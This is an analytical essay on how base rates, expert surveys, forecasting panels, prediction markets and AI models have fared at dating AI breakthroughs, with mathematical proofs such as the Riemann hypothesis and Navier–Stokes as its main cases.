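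A forecaster could also look at goals that people had already called hard for AI. Of four such goals, AI systems had reached three by January 2025: beating the world chess champion (work began around 1950 and succeeded in 1997), beating a top professional at Go (around 1968 to 2016) and predicting the shapes of proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments (around 1994 to 2020). The fourth, winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, dated from around 2019 and had gone about five years without success. Across the four goals, that makes three successes in 126 years of trying, or 2.4 percent a year, which gives a 5 percent chance of success within two years. If the forecaster counts only the years since 2015, because AI worked so differently before then, there are two successes in about 12 years of trying, and the two-year chance rises to 28 percent.

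| Past cases | Record by January 2025 | Chance within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered conjectures (Bergal) | Half-life of 117 years | 1.2% |
| Four hard goals for AI, from 1950 | 3 successes in 126 years of trying | 5% |
| AI applied to mathematics, from 2018 | 7 years without success | 20% |
| The same four goals, from 2015 | 2 successes in 12 years of trying | 28% |
| Language models applied to mathematics, from 2023 | 2 years without success | 40% |

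The highest chance is more than thirty times the lowest, even though every row describes the event correctly. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would resolve an old conjecture, be a success for a new tool and achieve a hard goal for AI.

A forecaster can mix the classes instead of choosing one. Putting 90 percent of the weight on old conjectures and 10 percent on AI applied to mathematics since 2018 would have given the proof a 3 percent chance. The initial weights depend on judgement, but evidence can correct them. The proof was about 17 times as likely under the AI class's rate of 20 percent as under the old conjectures' rate of 1.2 percent, so when it came in November 2026, the weight on the AI class should have risen from 10 percent to about 65 percent.

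That correction is fair only if the forecaster named the conjecture beforehand. If twenty famous conjectures each had an independent 1.2 percent chance of being resolved within two years, the chance that at least one would be resolved was 21 percent. Someone who asks at the end of 2026 how likely the Riemann hypothesis was to be resolved has picked it because it was resolved, and should learn less from the result.

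### What the records leave out

Bergal warns that people are perhaps more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the true half-life longer than 117 years. Mathematicians may also remember conjectures for being unusually hard, which would make the estimate too long. Nobody knows how far these two effects cancel. The data also contain few conjectures that stayed open for more than a few centuries, so the end of the curve is especially uncertain.

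The four AI goals have a worse problem, since three of them are famous partly because AI reached them. Adding two goals that had each gone fifty years without success, such as a robot that can do all the housework in an unfamiliar home, would change the record to three successes in 226 years and cut the two-year chance from 5 percent to under 3. There is no agreed list of goals that AI researchers took up and later dropped, so a forecaster can get almost any rate by choosing how many failures to include.

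Records of single experiments can also leave out failures. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 recorded improvements since May 2024 had made training 33 times as fast, an average gain of about 4 percent per improvement. Two of the most active contributors told METR in interviews that most of the working time had gone into ideas that failed. The list of improvements leaves those ideas out, so we can't use it to calculate how often an attempt succeeded, only how often the record fell.

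It is often unclear in advance what would count as a success for a training method. In 2015 nobody could have listed the transformer, the design that now underlies nearly all large language models, as an awaited breakthrough, because it hadn't been invented. People recognised it as a breakthrough after 2017, once they had seen what it made possible. A historian can therefore count the breakthroughs more easily than the designs that looked as promising at the time but failed.

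Even in mathematics, the number of AI successes depends on what people accept as a success. Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of open problems, and by early 2026 AI had helped with many of them. According to Scientific American, most of that help was advanced literature search, but in at least two cases a language model produced an original proof with little human input. Including the literature searches could raise the count from two to dozens.

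### How often do technologies jump?

AI Impacts also tried to measure how often technology in general makes sudden leaps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covered 38 trends in areas such as bridge spans, explosives and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The group measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity has been growing by two units a year, and five years after it stood at 600 someone pushes it to 800. That is a hundred years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. The group called a jump "large" if it was at least a hundred years, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside it.

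Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust. Nuclear weapons, for example, put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of its trend. Each trend had an average of 0.001 such jumps a year, or about a 1 percent chance of one per decade. AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its results as a loose upper limit for similar technologies. Katja Grace, one of its researchers, wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* that she would be surprised if closer checking added or removed more than three events.

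*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a rougher count by Nuño Sempere, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Sempere assumed that a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That would be 8 percent of technologies, whereas AI Impacts found a large, robust jump in 32 percent of trends. We would expect AI Impacts' figure to be higher if it had gone looking for jumps and Sempere had selected technologies more broadly.

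Two of the 38 trends measured AI, and neither contained a jump of more than ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest that a neural network called AlexNet won in 2012. Many researchers date the current era of AI from that win, but AlexNet's score wasn't far outside the trend of the previous two contests. Two years is a short trend, so this is weak evidence that nothing unusual happened, but it does show that an advance can change a field without departing far from the trend in measured performance.

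The study also doesn't give a rate for proofs. AI Impacts' earlier discussion, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, left out the jump that a measure makes when it first rises from zero, and a conjecture makes exactly that kind of jump when it is proved. A forecaster who applied 0.001 a year to the Riemann hypothesis would be using a rate for a different kind of event.

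### A few large innovations or many small ones?

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less computing power. If a few large innovations produce most of this improvement, a forecaster can count them and calculate a base rate, but a trend forecast should work better if the improvement comes from hundreds of small ones.

Older studies found mostly small improvements. In 2013, Grace compared progress in several kinds of software, including chess programs and physics simulations. Hernandez and Brown quote her conclusion in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that improvements tended to be incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve over the years. They also repeat her warning that people notice and measure the problems on which progress is fast.

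For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a statistical model to the published scores of about 230 systems. They estimate that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed to reach a given score halved every eight months or so, with a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 14 months. Over nine years that adds up to a factor of about 22,000. The transformer alone was worth a factor of 7.2. Because such gains multiply, its share of the total comes from logarithms:

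log 7.2 / log 22,000 = 0.20

On this estimate, one breakthrough, the transformer, supplied a fifth of the progress, or nearly two years' worth. But the interval for the transformer runs from 3.3 to 45.7, and Ho and colleagues caution that their method can't reliably measure single innovations. They recommend using experiments instead.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, removed or replaced one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computing power the model then needed. Most improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together gave only 7.9, because some of their effects overlapped.

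They then trained models of several sizes to compare the transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with model size. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest score, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolated to the computing budgets typical in 2023, the advantage grows to a factor of 352. A second innovation, a better way of dividing computing power between the size of the model and the amount of training data, contributes another factor of 3.7. Together, the two innovations account for 88 percent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, again on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that progress has come more in jumps than smoothly.

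The 88 percent depends on a long extrapolation, since their largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). A small error in the measured slope would change the 352 considerably. Their reconstruction also reaches a factor of only 3,360, while Ho and colleagues estimated 22,000. Better data and many small innovations could account for the remaining factor of 6.5, in which case the share of the two large innovations would fall to about 72 percent.

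Two major innovations in the eleven years from 2012 to 2023 would give a hazard rate of 0.18 a year, and a 30 percent chance of at least one more within two years. This estimate counts innovations that gave a gain of at least a factor of three at 2023 budgets. If the threshold is a factor of ten, only the transformer qualifies, and the chance falls to 17 percent. However, Ho and colleagues' central estimate for the transformer is 7.2, and under that estimate no innovation meets the higher threshold.

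### Why the count changes with the measure

The transformer is 8 or 352 times as efficient as the LSTM, depending on how much computing power is used in the comparison. The measured gain also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network at a time. The efficiency of these models grows by 63 percent a year relative to the LSTM, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. The growth comes entirely from using more computing power, which widens the transformer's existing lead over the LSTM.

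All of these figures also come from *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's record of *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text at the end of that stage, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He pointed out that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives some of his comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but its score of 137 was lower than o1's.

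A forecaster who identified breakthroughs by pretraining loss would have counted GPT-4.5 and missed reasoning models, which many people consider the main advance of 2024. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The models became far more useful over that period, but a forecaster tracking loss would have seen little progress.

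Reasoning models appear on a capability index as a steeper slope. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning model came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. At those rates, the new models move ahead of the old trend each year by only about a year and four months of progress, so a study that looks for jumps equal to ten years of progress would miss them. The date of the change is also unclear, because Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration in April 2024, five months before the release that supposedly caused it.

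AI Impacts' trends show the same dependence on what people measure. There was a large jump in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as ship size or building height, but in none of the 6 that tracked how well a product did its job. A builder can double the height of a tower if someone will pay for it, but height is rarely what the users of buildings want most. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no measure like temperature, where one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. Without such a measure, the size of a new model's improvement depends partly on the test.

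The same goes for how much of AI's progress comes from algorithms. Ho and colleagues credited them with 5 to 40 percent of the gains in predicting text, and computing power with the rest. *My picture of the present in AI* puts their share of overall progress at perhaps 60 or 80 percent. Anthropic's account is closer to the higher estimate. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in December 2026 that better algorithms had produced much of the recent gain in capability, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He also said the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had supposed.

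These estimates don't contradict each other, because the lower one stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Anthropic has an interest in looking efficient, and outsiders can't check its figures. But McCandlish was arguing for a lower legal threshold that would bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation, an odd request if the aim was only to impress investors. His remarks still don't provide a base rate for breakthroughs, because he doesn't say how much of the gains came from a few large innovations and how much from many small ones.

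### The outside view and the inside view

Psychologists say a forecaster takes the *outside view* when starting from a class of past cases, and the *inside view* when starting from the details of the case at hand and working out how the event would come about.

The main argument for the outside view is that people planning a project overlook obstacles they haven't thought of. Over 165 years, many mathematicians have had a reason to think their approach to the Riemann hypothesis would work, and none has succeeded. A base rate includes those failures, so a forecaster can use it without finding the flaw in the latest plan. AI Impacts applies this reasoning to AGI by starting from the low rate of jumps in other technologies, then asking whether AGI is different enough to justify departing from it. It found the arguments for a difference uncompelling, "but not decisively so".

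The best objection to relying on a base rate is that a reference class captures only what its members have in common, and the new case may differ from them in an important way. No earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis had used a machine that could search for proofs on its own and check them. A forecaster could switch to a class of AI cases, but that assumes AI matters more than the age of the problem. That assumption comes from reasoning about how the problem might be solved, which is the inside view.

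In January 2025, someone could have predicted from the way models were trained that they would keep improving until they could do research. Developers had begun to reward models for correct answers to problems that a computer can check. Because programs such as Lean can check proofs, training on mathematics could continue without human graders. This argument used the most relevant evidence available, and its prediction was correct.

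But someone could easily have used the same facts to predict that models would master contest problems, which have short solutions, and then stall on problems that need new concepts. Even people with inside knowledge couldn't tell how far the method would go. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has tracked the company's pretraining loss for years. He wrote in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that it was "not at all clear a priori" that its models would gain particular abilities at given levels of loss. When METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence on the speed of research, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. So a detailed mechanism can make a forecaster more confident without making the forecast more accurate.

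Forecasters can combine the two views by starting with a base rate and adjusting it for the evidence about the mechanism. If the progress of reasoning models by January 2025 was ten times as likely in a world where the proof would come within two years as in one where it would not, that evidence multiplies the odds by ten. A starting chance of 1.2 percent then becomes 11 percent, and a starting chance of 20 percent becomes 71 percent. Combining the views improves both forecasts, but the choice of class still matters a great deal. Forecasters must also avoid counting the same evidence twice, since a class of recent AI cases already reflects some of this progress.

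### When AI does the research

A base rate is useful only if the conditions that produced it continue. The half-life of 117 years pools conjectures by age, so one that was fifty years old in 1800 counts the same as one that was fifty years old in 2000, when far more mathematicians were working. If AI multiplies the number of serious attempts by ten, and each attempt is as good as before, the yearly rate rises from 0.6 to 6 percent and the two-year chance from 1.2 to 11 percent. The rise would be smaller if the new attempts were worse or relied on the same idea, as can happen with rival teams.

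Breakthroughs by AI also tend to arrive together. Pachocki writes that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when an upgrade to a better model suddenly brought a run of groundbreaking results. A forecaster who treated every failure as evidence of a low rate would have been most pessimistic just before the upgrade. Because the successes had a common cause, one of them should have raised the estimate for all the others. Bergal's curve can't capture this because it gives a conjecture the same chance of being resolved whatever happens to the rest.

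In such cases, forecasting the common cause first may be better. If there is a 20 percent chance that a sufficiently capable model will exist by a given date, and a 30 percent chance that such a model would prove the conjecture by then, the chance of a proof this way is 6 percent. Once the model exists, the chance rises to 30 percent, even though nobody has made progress on the conjecture itself.

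Pachocki thinks a similar avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. His analogy with mathematics has limits, some of which he mentions. Research on training relies more on experiments, and he attributes most of OpenAI's steep progress in 2026 to earlier research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. McCandlish also expects that AI's growing role in research on algorithms could speed up progress, even if training runs don't get much larger.

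The findings of Gundlach and colleagues are a reason for doubt. If the best innovations show their full value only in large models, an AI researcher can't recognise them from small, cheap experiments, and can't benefit much from them without more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with a deliberately extreme formula, in which A stands for the quality of the algorithms, T for the computing power used in training and C for the resulting capability:

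C = min(A, T) × T

If algorithm quality (A) is 100 and computing power (T) is 10, capability is 100. Doubling A changes nothing, because there is already too little computing power to make full use of the algorithms. Doubling T raises capability to 400.

The same work offers another explanation for the pattern. Developers may have looked for and found algorithms that suit large models because their computing power kept growing. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for a different kind, and the rate of discovery between 2012 and 2023 would then be a poor guide to how often they would find one.

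## How well have experts, forecasting panels and AI models dated AI breakthroughs?

Many forecasts of AI breakthroughs come from people's judgement, without a formula or a stated base rate. Some include dates, and by late 2026 a fair number of those could be checked.

### From old predictions to the 2022 tournament

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third of the predictors expected it 15 to 25 years after they made their prediction. Experts and non-experts gave similar dates, and the predictions that had already failed were similar to those whose dates were still in the future. The failed predictions were all too early, because in 2012 a prediction could only have failed if its date had passed without human-level AI.

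*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of experts. The median respondent gave even odds that high-level machine intelligence would arrive by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90 percent chance that it would by 2075, so it is too early to score these forecasts.

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, set up a contest in which forecasters predicted AI scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored 6.9 percent. The median forecast was 12.7 percent for June 2022 and 52 percent for June 2025. A Google model scored 50.3 percent in June 2022, so nearly four years of expected progress took less than a year.

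In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. One of its questions was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. About 90 of the participants were *superforecasters*, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. About 80 others were experts on AI or on other risks. The superforecasters' median was 2035 and the AI experts' was 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025.

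When the institute later scored the tournament, it found that superforecasters had put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at 2.3 percent and AI experts had put it at 8.6 percent. Both groups had also underestimated progress on three benchmarks, though by less. Depending on the benchmark, superforecasters had given models a 7 to 20 percent chance of scoring as high as they did, and experts had given them a 21 to 44 percent chance.

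### Four surveys of researchers

The longest series of expert forecasts is the *Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (ESPAI), which AI Impacts sends to people who have recently published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Researchers answered the latest round in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish it until September 2026.

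The survey includes two questions about general human-level performance. *High-level machine intelligence* means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labour* means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions concern feasibility, not adoption. The sample sizes below come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the 2024 dates come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

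| Round | Respondents | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence | Even odds of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The two dates in each row should be close together, since a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every job. They are 56 years apart in the latest round and were further apart in every earlier one. Grace and colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is that the occupation question follows several about particular jobs, including one in which respondents name a job likely to be among the last automated. People who have just thought about a specific job, such as surgeon, may give later dates than people thinking about "tasks".

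Forecasts also depend on the form of the question. Half of the respondents name the years by which an event has a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of happening. The other half give the probability that it will happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, respondents who named years gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving within 17 years, while those who gave probabilities put the same odds at 34 years. The published forecast of 2047 combines the two groups. Grace and colleagues take such effects as a sign that even the average answer may not be an accurate guide.

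The published date also depends on how the survey team combines the answers. The team fits a probability curve to each person's three answers and then averages the curves. Both steps involve judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Suppose six out of ten researchers think an event has a 50 percent chance of happening within ten years, with the same chance each year if it hasn't happened yet, while the other four think it won't happen this century. The median researcher's date is ten years away, but the average of the ten curves reaches 50 percent only after 26 years, when the six researchers' curves reach 83 percent.

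The survey respondents may also be unrepresentative. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it kept 1,580. According to Portfolio, staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. Company staff may well expect faster progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91 percent of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39 percent of US adults. People with strong views about AI's future don't seem to have dominated the responses, since only 7.6 percent of respondents in 2023 had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans, but this also means that most were answering a question they had not studied.

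The date researchers forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by thirteen years in the fourteen months that included the release of ChatGPT. They changed their forecasts after a public demonstration of progress that they had largely failed to predict in their earlier answers.

### Dating a famous proof

The survey also has questions about narrower tasks, including mathematics. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* describes the 2023 mathematics task as solving long-standing unsolved problems "such as a Millennium Prize problem". These are the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven prize problems, one of which, the Poincaré conjecture, already had a proof. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of doing this by 2050, 27 years after the survey. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years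 earlier.

A year later the date was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). This forecast seems to have moved later, while the one for high-level machine intelligence moved earlier. The change may be noise, since only about 250 people answered each task question in 2023.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) regularly asks a fixed group for dated forecasts. The group includes over 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, plus 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that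 a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent and another quarter at 30 percent. Many with high forecasts cited a January 2025 remark by the head of Google DeepMind that the company was close to solving one of the problems. Those with low forecasts mostly ignored the remark or discounted it as corporate talk.

The median forecast for Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) moved from August 2035 to December 2035 over the ten months to June 2026. Only 17 or 18 people had taken part. Bettors using play money were more hopeful. In July 2025, Mantic's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* showed a 55 percent chance for 2025 to 2029, though an almost identical market showed 31 percent.

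On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had proved that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. A fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time while its total energy stays finite. The proof establishes two of the four statements in the official problem, either of which would be enough to solve it. OpenAI released it in Lean as well as in ordinary mathematical writing.

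The attempt took less than a week. OpenAI had been training the new model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they decided to try their model on all the open ones. About 10,000 agents, copies of the model working in parallel, produced the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. In mid-August, even an OpenAI employee with full access could hardly have predicted the date, because the model didn't exist yet and nobody had decided to make the attempt. The rumour was partly wrong. It came from work by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. A partly wrong rumour about one team therefore led another team to the result, so rival teams' hazard rates can depend on each other in a way that formulas for independent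 teams leave out.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November and surprised people even after Navier–Stokes. On 6 October, OpenAI had announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that mathematicians saw as a step towards the full one. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that he had never expected to see even the weaker result in his lifetime, and that the full proof was "several orders of magnitude more shocking". Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. Alpöge and Claude had worked on it together for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

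Some experts judged the difficulty correctly but still had no basis for predicting a date. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people were fairly sure a proof would need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Keating's first impression was that the proof's ideas differ completely from those in OpenAI's earlier result. If so, Tao was right about what the problem required, and the new ideas came within eight months.

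### Scoring the Millennium forecasts

To compare these forecasts, we convert each into a chance that AI would solve a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2026. The conversion below assumes a constant hazard rate from the day of the forecast. Most forecasters probably expected the rate to rise, which would make their actual chances for 2026 lower than the ones shown.

| Forecast | Made in | What it gave | Implied chance by the end of 2026 |
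|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | October 2023 | Even odds within 27 years | 8% |
| ESPAI | December 2024 | Even odds by about 2054 | 5% |
| Play-money market | July 2025 | 55% for 2025–2029 | 23% |
| Metaculus | August 2025 | 26.8% before 2030 | 9% |
| LEAP experts | 2025 | 60% by 2040 | 9% |
| Metaculus | June 2026 | 26.5% before 2030 | 5% |

Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the LEAP panel, had given it a 7 percent chance of happening by December 2027 and calls his estimate "woefully off". One miss is weak evidence against any single forecaster, but the result favours the bettors over the surveyed researchers, because the bettors had given it about five times the probability.

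The rows also have different resolution criteria. ESPAI counts a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. The Millennium item may therefore have come true some months before September, which would make the error in the 2054 forecast slightly larger. LEAP accepts substantial help from AI, so both proofs qualify. Metaculus requires an AI system "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. Neither proof clearly meets those criteria, because Alpöge steered Claude towards an approach, and OpenAI's staff moved agents between problems and passed the best ideas from group to group. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes OpenAI's paper as joint work by mathematicians and AI models. The Clay Institute has a similar problem. Its president told the BBC that the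 prize rules dated from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times.

A Metaculus forecast of 2035 could therefore still prove right under the rules. But most people who read it wanted to know when AI would be able to solve such a problem, and the forecast was about nine years too late for that.

### LEAP's shorter forecasts

LEAP also asked for forecasts of benchmark scores and other quantities for the end of 2025 and 2026, and many of these can now be checked. In October 2026, Todd compared a selection of them with the outcomes. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems.

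| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most of the panel | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the panel's average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
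| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

Every one of these forecasts was too low. Todd finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did somewhat better. He finds that company leaders mostly overestimated it slightly. Experts also beat superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters built their records on politics and economics, where the safest assumption is often that next year will resemble this one, but that assumption leads to large underestimates when progress is speeding up.

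Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and did not calculate a score for the whole panel, so we can't use his comparison to measure how much worse the superforecasters were. He also found counterexamples. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may prove too high, and most forecasters, including Todd, were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. The panel's errors were mostly about what AI would be able to do.

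One of LEAP's most quoted results is the statement in *Introducing LEAP* that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI does years of research in days and outperforms any software engineer. A reader objected that this misreported the question. LEAP had asked what share of its panellists would, in 2030, pick each scenario as the best description of events. That share is not the probability of the scenario. A forecaster who was certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid" would expect most of the panel to choose something else, and might give rapid progress itself hardly any chance.

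### Can AI models date discoveries?

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built a test called CUSP to measure how well AI models, which have read far more research than any panellist, can forecast scientific findings. They wrote 17,429 questions based on 4,760 findings from January 2024 to March 2026, across eight disciplines. The questions are of four kinds: whether a finding would occur by a given date, which of four methods would achieve it, how the model itself would go about it, and when it would appear.

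The researchers tested six models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-4o and openly available GPT-OSS-20B, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Meta's Llama 3.3, and DeepSeek R1. The main scores cover only findings published after each model's training data ended.

The models did best at choosing the method, with GPT-5.4 picking the right one 79 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. All six models scored between about 45 and 53 percent when predicting whether a finding would occur, no better than chance. Answering "no" every time would have scored 57 percent. Their predicted dates were too late on average, by 5 months for Llama 3.3, 9.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 36 months for GPT-4o.

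A question about painkillers shows the typical failure. Researchers had found that certain drugs strengthen morphine's pain relief in mice without adding to its effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered no when asked whether anyone would show this by December 2025, citing the low base rate of such a specific finding. But it answered yes to an altered version of the question in which the drugs did not strengthen the pain relief. When asked to date the actual finding, it gave November 2029, almost four years too late.

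The near-chance scores may be weak evidence about forecasting ability. Many of the findings that "did not occur" are real results with a detail changed, so a model has to tell the true version from a close copy. GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50 percent on findings published before its training data ended, which it could have read, so the test must also measure something other than foresight, probably memory for fine detail.

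A selection effect could also explain the late dates, because every date question concerns something that had happened by March 2026. If a large number of possible findings each had a hazard rate of 0.2 a year, a perfect forecaster would give each a median wait of three and a half years. About a third of them would happen within two years, after an average wait of 11 months. Scoring the forecaster on that third alone would make the dates look two and a half years too late, even though every forecast was correct.

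This can't account for everything, because models given the same questions gave very different dates. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 both finished training before the first finding appeared, yet GPT-4o's dates were on average 31 months later than Llama's. Llama was the weakest of the six at choosing methods but had the best score for dates. Answering "February 2025" to every question would have been within 13 months of every finding. So a model can do well on dates by habitually guessing early ones, and Llama's result doesn't show that it understood the research better.

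The models forecast better when they could search the web for information from before the training cutoff, but they still made errors. The newest model in the study had training data up to August 2025, so the results don't show how well the much stronger systems of late 2026 would do. A better test for those systems would include questions about research that people tried and failed to complete, since a forecaster needs to recognise failures as well as successes.

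### Why the errors changed direction

The predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected failed by being too early, while nearly all the forecasts from 2021 onwards failed by being too late. Part of this contrast comes from when the forecasts were scored. A forecast that an event will happen in 2054 can prove too late as early as 2026, if the event happens then, but can't prove too early until 2054. Anyone who scores long-range forecasts today will therefore find late ones first, just as Armstrong and Sotala could find only early ones.

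LEAP's forecasts for the end of 2025 don't have that problem, since they could have missed in either direction, and they were still too low. Todd's explanation is persuasive here. At the start of 2025, forecasters had seen an older, slower trend and about a year of faster progress, and many of them guessed something in between. The error from that compromise grows quickly. If a quantity might double every four months or every eight, a cautious forecaster might assume six and expect it to grow about sixfold in 16 months. If it actually doubles every four months, it grows sixteenfold in that time.

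Todd also thinks he misread low benchmark scores. On a steady exponential path, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20, but it looks trivial. He had expected a score of 10 percent to rise next to about 12. The forecasters in Steinhardt's contest, who started from a score of 6.9 percent, may have made the same mistake.

For some kinds of work, expected dates have moved later instead. Of 18 tasks in the 2016 ESPAI survey, respondents in the 2022 and 2023 rounds gave later dates for 15. They also judged truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants harder to automate than respondents had in 2016, and AI researchers easier. The fast progress since then has come mostly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Forecasters in 2016 had little reason to expect progress to be concentrated there. The same training methods contributed to the Olympiad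 medal, the FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro results, and the two Millennium proofs, so the recent forecasting misses share a cause.

### Were trends easier than single events?

One way to measure a forecast's error is to divide the expected wait by the actual wait. For MATH, the forecasters expected a wait of 46 months for a score that models almost reached in under 11, a ratio of about four. The ratio was two for a panellist who in August 2025 expected a three-hour time horizon at the end of 2026. For the Olympiad gold medal, it was a little under three for the experts and over four for the superforecasters. For a Millennium problem, it was about nine on Metaculus and seventeen for ESPAI's forecast of 2054.

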